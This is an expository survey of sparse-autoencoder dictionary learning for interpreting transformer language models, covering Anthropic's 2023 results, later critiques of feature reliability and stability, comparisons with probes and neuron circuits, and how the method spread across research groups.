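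In a separate test, Claude used the explanations to predict how features and neurons affect the output. For each unit, it saw 100 tokens, half chosen at random and half from those the unit made most likely, and judged which ones the unit would promote. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations had an advantage, because Claude had seen each unit's top ten tokens when writing its explanation. The researchers left those ten out of the test, but the next fifty were probably similar. The neuron explanations had the same advantage but did much worse.

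### Loss recovered

Even if every feature were interpretable, the dictionary might leave out much of what the layer does. To estimate how much it captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measured how well the transformer still predicted text. They compared this with setting the whole layer to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{SAE}}{L_{zero} - L_{model}}$$

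Here $L_{model}$ is the transformer's normal loss, $L_{SAE}$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{zero}$ is its loss with the layer set to zero. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.21 and 4.0, respectively. The layer reduces the loss from 4.0 by 1.0, and the reconstruction reduces it by 0.79, so the loss recovered is 79%.

The dictionary with 4,096 features recovered 79%, and the largest, with 131,072 features and the same sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues expected this trend to continue, with each further gain requiring ever more features that matter ever less often. The last few per cent may therefore contain a very large number of rare features, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to list them all.

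They warned readers not to take these percentages at face value, partly because setting a layer to zero is an unusually harsh comparison. The rest of the model was never trained with a layer that outputs nothing, so $L_{zero}$ is very high and almost any replacement looks good next to it. In Nanda's model, his autoencoder recovered 92% of the loss, but replacing every neuron's activation with its average value, which carries no information about the text, recovered 25%. If we count from 25% instead of zero, his autoencoder recovered (92 − 25)/(100 − 25), or about 89%.

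A dictionary could also recover a high percentage of the loss without capturing the MLP layer's more complicated computations, because most of the layer's contribution to the loss seems to come from fairly simple ones. In informal experiments, Bricken and colleagues got similar percentages by training a new transformer with a much smaller MLP layer.

Loss recovered also doesn't measure interpretability. The 512 neurons, treated as a dictionary, would recover 100% of the loss because they reproduce the activations exactly. The 79% figure is meaningful only because the features are sparse and many of them are interpretable. Some of the features that contribute to it may still be polysemantic at low activations or not interpretable at all.

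An Anthropic experiment from early 2024 showed that loss recovery and interpretability can move in opposite directions. The researchers suspected that shrinkage was partly responsible for the loss their autoencoders failed to recover, so they tried a penalty that levels off for strong activations and therefore doesn't shrink them. They reported that the new autoencoders recovered more of the loss at the same sparsity, often by a wide margin, but had features that were much harder to interpret. Some fired on more than 10% of all tokens. The researchers could not fix this and abandoned the penalty.

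A better measure would replace the feature activations with values predicted from the written explanations, so that it counted only what people had explained. Bricken and colleagues estimated that the simplest version would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one 4,096-token passage with 100,000 features, because a large language model would have to predict every feature's activation on every token.

### How many features the two models share

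The Arabic feature's match was better than average but not exceptional. For each feature in the main dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found the feature in the second transformer's dictionary with the most similar activations. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two transformers' neurons in the same way.

The comparison favours features somewhat, because each feature had thousands of possible matches and each neuron only 512. Still, if the autoencoder divided up the activations arbitrarily, it would be unlikely to find such similar features in two separately trained models.

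Features with similar activations did not always have similar logit weights. The activations of one pair had a correlation of 0.98, but the pair's logit weights were negatively correlated. Both features fire on an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations and predict the full stop that follows. Only the full stop has a high weight in either model. The thousands of other weights seem to be interference, and they make no practical difference because the models already assign those tokens very low probabilities. When the researchers counted only the effect on tokens that actually came next, features with similar activations had similar effects too.

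The two transformers had the same architecture and training data, so this test can't show whether very different models would share features. It also doesn't show how many of the shared features come from the text itself. Comparisons with other studies give some evidence of wider agreement. Anthropic's SoLU models had neurons for base64, hexadecimal and text in capitals, and the one-layer dictionaries contain features for all three. The dictionaries also contain a German feature like one that Riggs found in Pythia-70M, and features for French and for the phrase "prime factors" like those that Gurnee and colleagues had reported. These examples came from looking for similarities, so they don't show how common such matches are.

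### From one base64 feature to many

Features that looked like single units in small dictionaries divided into more specific ones in larger dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 features has one feature for base64, which fires on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

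At first the researchers thought the three base64 features might be a mistake. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives digits a much lower weight. This is because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, such as "89", so a single-digit token is almost never followed by another digit.

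The remaining feature had no obvious rule until someone noticed that it responded strongly to a token that stands for six spaces in a row. The researchers decoded the strings that activated it most and found readable text, which the strings for the other two features did not contain. Nobody had expected such a small model to make this distinction, so a search for features that people had thought of in advance would have missed it.

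Features for common words split in the same way. The smallest dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which raises the scores of general terms such as "denominator" and "theorem". A larger one has a feature for "the" in machine learning, which raises the scores of words such as "dataset", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which does the same for words such as "subgroup". One of the largest dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Features sometimes merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so the pattern isn't a simple tree.

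Splitting also explained why the small dictionaries contained many features that fired on every occurrence of a single token, such as the letter P at the start of a word. These features were puzzling because a transformer can learn what tends to follow a token without using its MLP layer. In larger dictionaries, the P feature was replaced by many features for P in different contexts, each with its own predictions. The small dictionary had apparently blended them because it had too few features to represent them separately. A feature can therefore appear to have a single, clear meaning and still not be one of the units that the model uses.

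These results cast serious doubt on the idea of a fixed number of true features. Conjecture had looked for the correct dictionary size by watching for dead features and comparing dictionaries, and Anthropic's researchers had hoped to find it with their information measure. On real activations, however, dictionaries with hundreds of features active at once could score better on that measure than sparser ones, and the scores did not generally match how interpretable the features seemed. Larger dictionaries also kept yielding new and rarer features, with no sign of a limit.

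Bricken and colleagues suggested that a dictionary of unlimited size might find an ideal set of very specific features, arranged in tight clusters. A smaller dictionary would return one broad feature for each cluster or part of a cluster. On this view, choosing the right size is less important than it had seemed, because a small dictionary still gives a useful summary of what a larger one would show in more detail. They also suggested that some features belong to continuous families, in which case features could keep splitting forever as the dictionary grows.

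The L1 penalty may also cause some of the splitting, because an autoencoder can lower it by merging features that occur together. If the model represents "the" and physics separately, an autoencoder with spare capacity can reduce its penalty by adding a feature for "the in physics", even though the model has no such unit.

Bricken and colleagues accepted that this might be part of the explanation, but thought the model probably does have some of these combined features. If it represented "the" and physics separately, their effects on the logits would add up. The "the" feature would raise the logits of all nouns, and the physics feature would raise those of all physics words, including verbs. A combined feature could raise the logits of physics nouns by more than the sum of the two, which would give sharper predictions. Their experiments did not test how much of the splitting comes from the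 model and how much from the penalty.

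## Later tests of the 2023 evidence

As with feature splitting, the causes of the other 2023 results are uncertain. A feature might look meaningful because of the text or the way autoencoders train, rather than what the model learned. Later researchers tried to separate these influences by, for example, replacing the trained model with a random one or training many dictionaries on the same activations.

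### Features from random networks

Bricken and colleagues had tested whether the structure already present in text could produce interpretable features on its own. They made a control model by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their trained transformer. Many features in the control's dictionary fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others fired on parts of a recognisable context, such as LaTeX or code, but the researchers could not find a sensible rule for which parts. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the tokens alone would.

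In January 2025, a larger study seemed to find the opposite. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they gave trained models new random noise in place of each token, so that a word never had the same vector twice.

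A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder. It then read text with some tokens marked and judged whether those were the tokens on which the feature fired. For the largest Pythia model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones.

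The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions. Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero if a feature fires on only one token, and ln 8, about 2.1, if its activation is spread evenly over eight. It rose with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in the random models. The random networks therefore mostly produced single-token features, as Anthropic's control had.

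Single-token features get high automated scores because a short explanation, such as "fires on the word 'nature'", predicts their activations almost perfectly. Anthropic's researchers reached their conclusion by reading the features and looking for anything more complicated.

It also makes sense that a random network would have some interpretable features. Suppose that an input vector is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

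$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

A random network can keep the same few features active and change only their directions. Heap and colleagues found signs that it can also make its input look sparser. When they passed ordinary word vectors through a random two-layer network, autoencoders could reconstruct the results with sparser features than the original vectors had needed. Heap and colleagues did not determine which of these effects explains the scores in transformers.

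The study's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later version makes a narrower claim about the scores and states that autoencoders may well capture more from trained models than from random ones.

The automated scores also cover only part of the 2023 evidence. Bricken and colleagues had checked how their features affected the model's predictions, which are not used to train the autoencoder. Nobody can run the same check on a random network, because its predictions are useless with or without the autoencoder. The Arabic feature's effect on predictions for Arabic text is therefore much better evidence that the model uses the feature than any score based on when it fires.

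*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem extends well beyond sparse autoencoders. The title refers to a neuroscience study that showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations during an MRI scan. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. According to the paper, probing and even some causal methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of random neural networks, so researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

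### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised the dictionary. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- One had random decoder directions that never changed, so only the encoder could learn.
- Another had random encoder directions that never changed. It could still learn its decoder and the thresholds at which features fire.
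- The last could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The last version performed nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder. In one design, a language model that had read a feature's explanation could correctly tell 88% of the time whether a passage activated the feature, compared with 90% for the ordinary autoencoder. In another design, the restricted autoencoder captured 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85%.

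However, a limit of 0.8 still lets directions change substantially. In the 2,304 dimensions of this residual stream, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to any particular target, so a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach about 0.6 with the target (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The result shows that features can look interpretable when their directions are only roughly right, but not that random directions work as well as learned ones.

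The other two versions, which are stricter tests, captured only 58% and 60% of the variation. With a random encoder, roughly 30% of the features still had explanations that were right more than 70% of the time. That is far fewer than in a trained dictionary, but enough that a few attractive examples are weak evidence. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders rather than a verdict on the method.

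### The same activations, a different seed

Bricken and colleagues had matched features between two separately trained transformers and found a median correlation of 0.72. They took this as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model. A simpler test is to train two autoencoders on the same transformer, changing only their random starting weights. If the activations have one correct decomposition, the two learned dictionaries should be nearly identical.

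Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then matched the features one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

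Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine, about 35% of the features in any one autoencoder still appeared in none of the others. Shared features had better explanations on average, but many of the rest were interpretable too. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in a second autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder might never have learned that a dictionary for this layer could include the legal feature.

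Most of these autoencoders used the newer TopK design. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between autoencoders with an L1 penalty, which both groups used in 2023. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) measured the difference on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 16,384 features. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK autoencoders from different seeds. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%.

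| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variation explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 autoencoder was much more consistent, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. It needed 91 active features to explain about as much of the variation as TopK did with 32. Even then, only 0.6% of its features were unstable, compared with 5.3% for TopK.

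So the results on random seeds are less damaging to the 2023 dictionaries than they seem from the figures of 30% and 42% alone. But consistency across seeds doesn't show that a dictionary is correct, since the L1 penalty can lead every autoencoder to merge the same features.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that explanations of unstable features mentioned fragments of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they fire. Longer training did not eliminate the unstable features, and their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

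Unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every dictionary. To see how this could happen, the researchers made synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions spread over the whole space, while the other twenty lay in a single plane. Different autoencoders found the eighty almost every time, but a feature learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. With twenty directions crowded into two dimensions, an autoencoder can divide up the plane in many ways, and the seed determines which one it learns. If some features form continuous families, as Bricken and colleagues suggested, they would create the same kind of ambiguity.

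Consistency between seeds distinguished a trained model from a random one, which automated scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, explanations could still score highly, but most of the stable features disappeared. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should routinely report consistency, found that TopK dictionaries could reach an average correlation of about 0.80 between runs with suitable design and training.

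### Larger dictionaries and combined features

Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this by moving features between dictionaries, using eight for one layer of GPT-2 small that ranged from 768 to 98,304 features.

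Adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one sometimes improved the reconstruction and sometimes made it worse. An improvement meant that the feature carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the sum now included it twice. Both kinds of feature were common, so a small dictionary can summarise some of what a larger one contains but misses other parts completely.

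Larger dictionaries also contained features that seemed to combine several features of a smaller one. The paper illustrates this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features covers every combination, but needs two of them for a blue square. A dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower sparsity penalty, even though it describes the model less well.

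To look for features that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one's dictionary directions. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that stood for scientists, Germany and famous people. Many of the parts resembled features in smaller dictionaries. The researchers concluded that no dictionary size is likely to give a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and advised choosing a size to suit the task.

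The Einstein example does not show that the model lacks a unit for Einstein. If the model had one, its direction might well be close to those for scientists and Germany, because it should make many of the same words more likely. Breaking the direction into parts shows how it relates to other directions, but we would have to test the model's behaviour to find out whether it treats Einstein as more than a combination of those parts.

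### Feature absorption

A feature can also fail to fire on tokens that its label covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features that seem to detect a word's first letter. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 fires on most tokens that begin with "s" but not on "short", although the model can spell the word. Feature 1085 fires on "short" and its variants instead.

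The sparsity penalty causes this, just as it causes autoencoders to merge features that always occur together. The autoencoder can give the "short" feature a direction halfway between the two original directions and switch off the general feature on "short". The reconstruction is still perfect, and if the two original directions are perpendicular, the total strength falls from 2, with both features active, to about 1.41. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

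The researchers confirmed absorption in a test with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The researchers then changed the data so that one feature, present 5% of the time, occurred only alongside another that was present 25% of the time. The autoencoder's unit for the more general feature then stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. This absorption gives an average total activation of about 0.27, compared with 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 when the two features are represented separately.

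To check that feature 1085 carried the spelling information in Gemma, the researchers trained a linear probe to find the direction in the activations that best indicates "starts with S". Feature 1085's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as feature 6510's was, but on "short" feature 1085 fired about five times as strongly as 6510 normally does, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing only the part of the feature outside the probe's direction had no significant effect.

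Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by others and some they trained themselves with L1 penalties. Wider and sparser dictionaries showed more absorption. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it includes only cases in which one specific feature completely replaces the general one.

Absorption may explain why, in the 2023 results, Anthropic's Arabic feature failed to fire on the prefix "al-" while another Arabic feature fired each time. The cause could also be ordinary splitting, in which two features divide a category along a sensible line. With absorption, the general feature has exceptions that nobody could guess from its label. This matters for safety because a deception feature could look reliable in every example someone checks and still fail to fire on the one kind of deception that has its own feature.

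### Probing and editing

Even a dictionary with these faults might be useful. One practical test is to detect a property of the text from a model's activations. The standard tool is a linear probe trained on labelled examples, and the alternative is one or a few dictionary features that track the property.

These comparisons have often favoured the simpler methods. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks. Korznikov and colleagues cite this work alongside other critical studies from the same year, including a comparison of probing methods by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that methods trained on labelled data often outperform sparse dictionaries.

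In the first-letter experiments, Chanin and colleagues compared a linear probe for each letter with the dictionary feature most similar to it. No autoencoder they tested matched the probe. Features from very sparse dictionaries were usually correct when they fired but missed many words, while those from less sparse dictionaries caught more words but made more false detections. Using several features together sometimes helped. One dictionary, for instance, had separate features for "l" and "L", and a classifier that used both did much better than either alone.

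The probe has an advantage over a dictionary feature because it learns from labels and can use the whole activation vector, while the feature is learned without labels. The comparison is still a fair test of usefulness, because anyone who wants to monitor a model for a known property can usually collect some labels.

A single feature that predicts a property well is weak evidence that the dictionary is right. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with tasks such as recognising a person's profession or the topic of a news story. At one level of sparsity, the best single feature scored 0.70 in both a dictionary of random directions and a fully trained one, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With a random encoder, the score was 0.65. Among more than 70,000 features, a few will correlate with almost any common property by chance.

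Training made more difference in the editing test. The task was to change features so that a model given the statement that Paris is in France would place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. Trained dictionaries scored about 0.72 to 0.74 at the less sparse settings. Dictionaries of random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, and the version with a random encoder scored 0.63 at the one setting reported. Only the version whose directions could change to a limited extent during training did as well as the trained dictionaries, scoring as high as 0.78.

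The case for dictionaries is stronger when researchers don't know what to look for, because a probe can find only what someone has labelled. Arora and colleagues list comparing datasets and comparing models among their applications. They also cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, who used a related kind of learned dictionary to trace how a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. The model first identifies the state, then the capital. Tracing this process is a more impressive use of learned features than detecting a labelled property, because it reveals an intermediate step that the model never writes down.

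### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues then asked whether tracing a circuit requires a dictionary at all. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs such as "The parents", which should lead to "are", and "The parent", which should lead to "is". To test a circuit, they kept its units and fixed everything else at its average activation. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

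$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{circuit} - m_{none}}{m_{model} - m_{none}}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs, and $m_{none}$ is its value when every unit is fixed at its average. If the full model gives a difference of 4, the circuit gives 3.8 and the model with every unit fixed gives 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. A reverse test fixed only the circuit's units, which should destroy the preference for the right verb.

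About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. The researchers did about as well with features from published sparse autoencoders that had eight times as many features as dimensions. Using neurons required no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error, whereas a circuit built from dictionary features may have to include the part of the activations that the autoencoder did not reproduce.

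Neurons had looked worse in earlier circuit studies partly because those studies used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after the matrix $W_{out}$ has mixed the neurons together, rather than the neurons themselves. That output space has no privileged basis, and circuits made from its coordinates were about 100 times larger. The Pythia group's main comparison, on the residual stream, had a similar weakness.

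The rest of the improvement came from a better way of choosing the units. A common method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's importance by moving its activation in small steps from one sentence's value to the other's and measuring the effect. With this method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than dictionary circuits. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations for the sentence at hand and needs one calculation instead of ten. They used these approximations only to choose the neurons and tested the circuits on the original model.

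The city-to-capital result was also reproduced with neurons. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

This result is consistent with the 2023 ratings, in which a person or a language model tried to explain one neuron at a time across varied text. A neuron that responds to plural nouns, Korean and HTTP requests would score badly in those ratings. In a set of short English sentences about parents and athletes, only its response to plurals matters, so it could be a useful part of the circuit. However, the result does undermine the inference that, because single neurons are hard to label, researchers need a dictionary to find small circuits. The detailed comparison covers only simple grammatical tasks, so neurons may do less well on behaviour that involves more varied text.

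Newer ratings of single neurons agree with earlier ones. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model described what activates a neuron, then used the description to pick out other text that activates it. For 100 neurons from an ordinary small transformer, its picks were right 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Making the transformer much wider raised accuracy to only 66.7%. Accuracy was 86.6% for neurons from an equally wide model trained with just a few neurons active at a time.

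Other researchers have tried to understand neurons from their weights. A neuron reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another. It strengthens what it detects if the two directions are similar and weakens it if they are opposite. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) found that strengthening is typical of the early and middle layers across several models, while most neurons in later layers lean towards weakening.

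Most recent models use gated neurons, which read from two directions instead of one:

$$\text{activation} = \text{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{in} \cdot x)$$

Swish is a smooth function close to ReLU, but it gives slightly negative outputs for negative inputs. Each factor can be positive or negative, so there are four combinations of signs. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) introduced a tool that shows text for each combination separately.

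They used it on a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B that writes in the direction of the word "again". For two of the combinations they found no pattern in the text. A third occurred before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". When both factors were negative, the strongest activations occurred where "again" was a likely next word, for example after "once". Even these were much smaller than the activations for the other combinations, so someone looking only at the neuron's strongest examples overall would have missed them.

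Gerstner and Schütze's work complicates any attempt to repeat the 2023 ratings on a current model. Anthropic's transformer had ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative and come from a single input direction. Rating a gated neuron the same way would mix four kinds of activation and could make it look less interpretable than it is. Their work doesn't compare neurons with dictionary features, so it can't show which unit is better.

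## How quickly other groups took up dictionary learning

Anthropic published its study of a one-layer model on 4 October 2023, a few weeks after the Pythia paper. The two groups decomposed different models with separate code, and both found interpretable features. The strength of this agreement as evidence depends partly on how independently the groups worked.

### Two groups with a common source

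Both groups started from the same ideas. *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed dictionary learning in September 2022, and Conjecture tested sparse autoencoders that December. Conjecture thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for commenting on a draft of its report. By June 2023, Bricken had replicated the report's results on synthetic data. The Pythia group had a closer link to Conjecture because Lee Sharkey supervised its project.

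Bricken and colleagues also credited Conjecture's work, and called the Pythia project a parallel investigation motivated by Anthropic's toy models. Three days after Anthropic's paper, a member of the Pythia group posted *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, which said that both groups had followed Conjecture's lead, though the writer didn't know how directly Conjecture had inspired Anthropic. The writer believed that each group had been pleasantly surprised to learn of the other's work.

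The groups shared an idea but ran separate experiments, so their agreement is good evidence that the results don't depend on one team's code or one model. It is much weaker evidence that researchers starting from scratch would have chosen sparse autoencoders.

Sharkey later estimated that Conjecture's report had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. This is a guess by a co-author, but it fits what Anthropic was doing at the time. Its researchers were already testing classical dictionary learning by May 2023, so they would probably have reached autoencoders soon anyway. Sharkey also thought the outcome partly justified Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, rough results, which some had criticised.

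The groups did not stay separate. By January 2025, Hoagy Cunningham, the Pythia paper's lead author, was co-writing Anthropic's notes on dictionary learning.

### Speech recognition and an open replication

The first application to speech came out in late September 2023, before Anthropic's paper. In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, EllenaR (2023) studied the smallest version of the speech-recognition model, which has 39 million parameters. Sharkey supervised this project too. EllenaR trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of the part of the model that processes audio, then listened to the two-second clips that activated each feature most. The features often corresponded to phonemes, the individual sounds of speech.

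The study showed that the method could be applied to audio models, but not that it was necessary for interpreting them. Many individual neurons also seemed to respond to one phoneme each, and EllenaR did not compare them with the dictionary features. Some of those neurons responded to other sounds when they fired more weakly, but EllenaR did not report checking the dictionary features for the same behavior. Audio remained a minor application. In March 2026, researchers who had trained autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper still described the area as underexplored.

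Neel Nanda's replication of the Anthropic study, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, was available by early December 2023. It came with two trained autoencoders, rough training code and a tutorial. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU. Anthropic's researchers had advised Nanda, for example, to keep tokens from the same passage out of the same training batch, so the replication was not fully independent.

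Nanda also pointed out that autoencoders trained on neurons waste much of their capacity. The model had 2,048 neurons, but its MLP layer wrote to a residual stream with only 512 dimensions. The output matrix $W_{out}$ therefore discarded at least 1,536 (75%) of the 2,048 dimensions before they could affect the rest of the model. An autoencoder trained on the layer's output avoids this waste and is a quarter of the size. However, the output has no privileged basis, so the features are harder to compare with neurons.

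### Attention layers

Logan Riggs of the Pythia group had tried sparse autoencoders on the output of attention layers by October 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* followed in January 2024 with a fuller study of a two-layer model. It came from a two-week project in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The dictionary had 16,384 features and took one night to train on one GPU. Of the first 50 features, 38 were alive, and the researchers judged about 31 of those interpretable.

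They could trace these features back further than Anthropic had traced its MLP features. Before the ReLU, a feature's activation is a dot product between its encoder weights $w$ and the outputs $z$ of all the attention heads, plus a bias. It therefore splits into one term for each head:

$$w \cdot z + b = \sum_h w_h \cdot z_h + b$$

One feature fired when "board" had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A single induction head accounted for 94% of the variation in its activation. When the researchers removed the feature, 82% of the resulting increase in loss fell on tokens where "board" was the correct prediction. At low activations, though, the feature often fired on unrelated text.

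They also found 586 other features that seemed to play the same role for other tokens. The model had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a complete family of such features would need a dictionary at least three times as wide as theirs. If a model has many such families, listing all its features could take an impractical amount of compute. In June 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues reported interpretable features in the attention layers of models with up to 2 billion parameters (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*).

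### GPT-2 and shared tools

In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released twelve dictionaries for GPT-2 small, one for the residual stream at each layer, with about 25,000 features each. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* also explains how training had become faster. A week earlier, training an autoencoder with 50,000 features had taken Bloom 20 hours and cost about $10. Training one with 25,000 features now took three hours.

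Bloom credited several pieces of advice, much of it from Anthropic. One was to use ghost gradients, a technique that adds a loss term to push dead features towards the part of the activations the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Within a day of the release, a reader found an error in Bloom's implementation. Further tests suggested that much of the drop in dead features Bloom had attributed to ghost gradients came from the smaller dictionary. The autoencoders were still usable, since replacing one layer's activations with their reconstruction raised GPT-2's loss from about 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer.

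Other researchers could then study features without training anything themselves. *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) provided a shared code library for training and analysing autoencoders. Neuronpedia, a website that shows the text that activates each feature, also let visitors test features on their own sentences. Its designers thought these tests were important because the examples that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading.

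Neuronpedia's history follows the wider change from neurons to dictionaries. According to Lin (2025), *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, the site began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2's neurons. It included a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons, and about half of the more than 10,000 explanations scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024, Lin and Bloom closed the game and refocused the site on sparse autoencoders.

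### Measuring the growth

One rough measure of how fast the method spread is the number of forum posts that link to Conjecture's report or Nanda's replication and mention sparse coding, sparse autoencoders or dictionaries in their titles. There were five such posts between April and June 2023, and four in each of the next three quarters. This count probably understates the growth, because later authors could cite newer work instead. It misses at least two posts about sparse autoencoders that were on the forum by early April 2024.

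The number of public features rose much faster. Neuronpedia had pages for more than 600,000 features when it announced its change of direction in March 2024. A year later, Lin counted more than 60 million features and similar units from 11 models. This hundredfold increase measures how many features researchers had produced, not how many anyone had studied, and a single release could add tens of millions.

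The field was small. In April 2024, Anthropic's researchers estimated on their Transformer Circuits Thread that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, and that their own team had 17 people. A few dozen researchers could therefore change the field's main method within months.

### A test with known features

Some early results were discouraging. The transformer trained on Othello moves offered a rare test, because researchers already knew that linear classifiers could read the state of the board from its activations. In a March 2024 research report, a sparse autoencoder recovered only 9 of 180 board-state features. Another team commented that it had gotten similar results when it trained autoencoders on the original Othello model with several dictionary sizes and L1 penalties.

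Othello may be an unusually hard case. Every square is in some state at every move, so many board features are active at once, while the L1 penalty favours descriptions that use only a few. But the test showed that an autoencoder can miss features that a real network represents as directions, so language-model researchers couldn't rule out similar gaps.

### Dictionaries for the largest models

Bricken and colleagues had expected the next obstacle to be engineering. They calculated that a dictionary with 100 features per neuron for a 10,000-neuron MLP layer would have about 20 billion parameters, because its encoder and decoder would each need 10,000 × 1,000,000 weights. Learning rare features might also require a large share of the original model's training text, so training the dictionary could take more compute than training the model. They were still optimistic, because the leading AI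 companies are good at scaling.

Google DeepMind moved to larger models in April 2024, when Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested their gated autoencoders on Gemma-7B. Dictionaries with millions of features followed within weeks:

| Date | Laboratory | Model | Dictionary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic | One-layer transformer | Up to 131,072 features |
| May 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | Up to about 34 million |
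| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 16 million |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million each, over 30 million in total |

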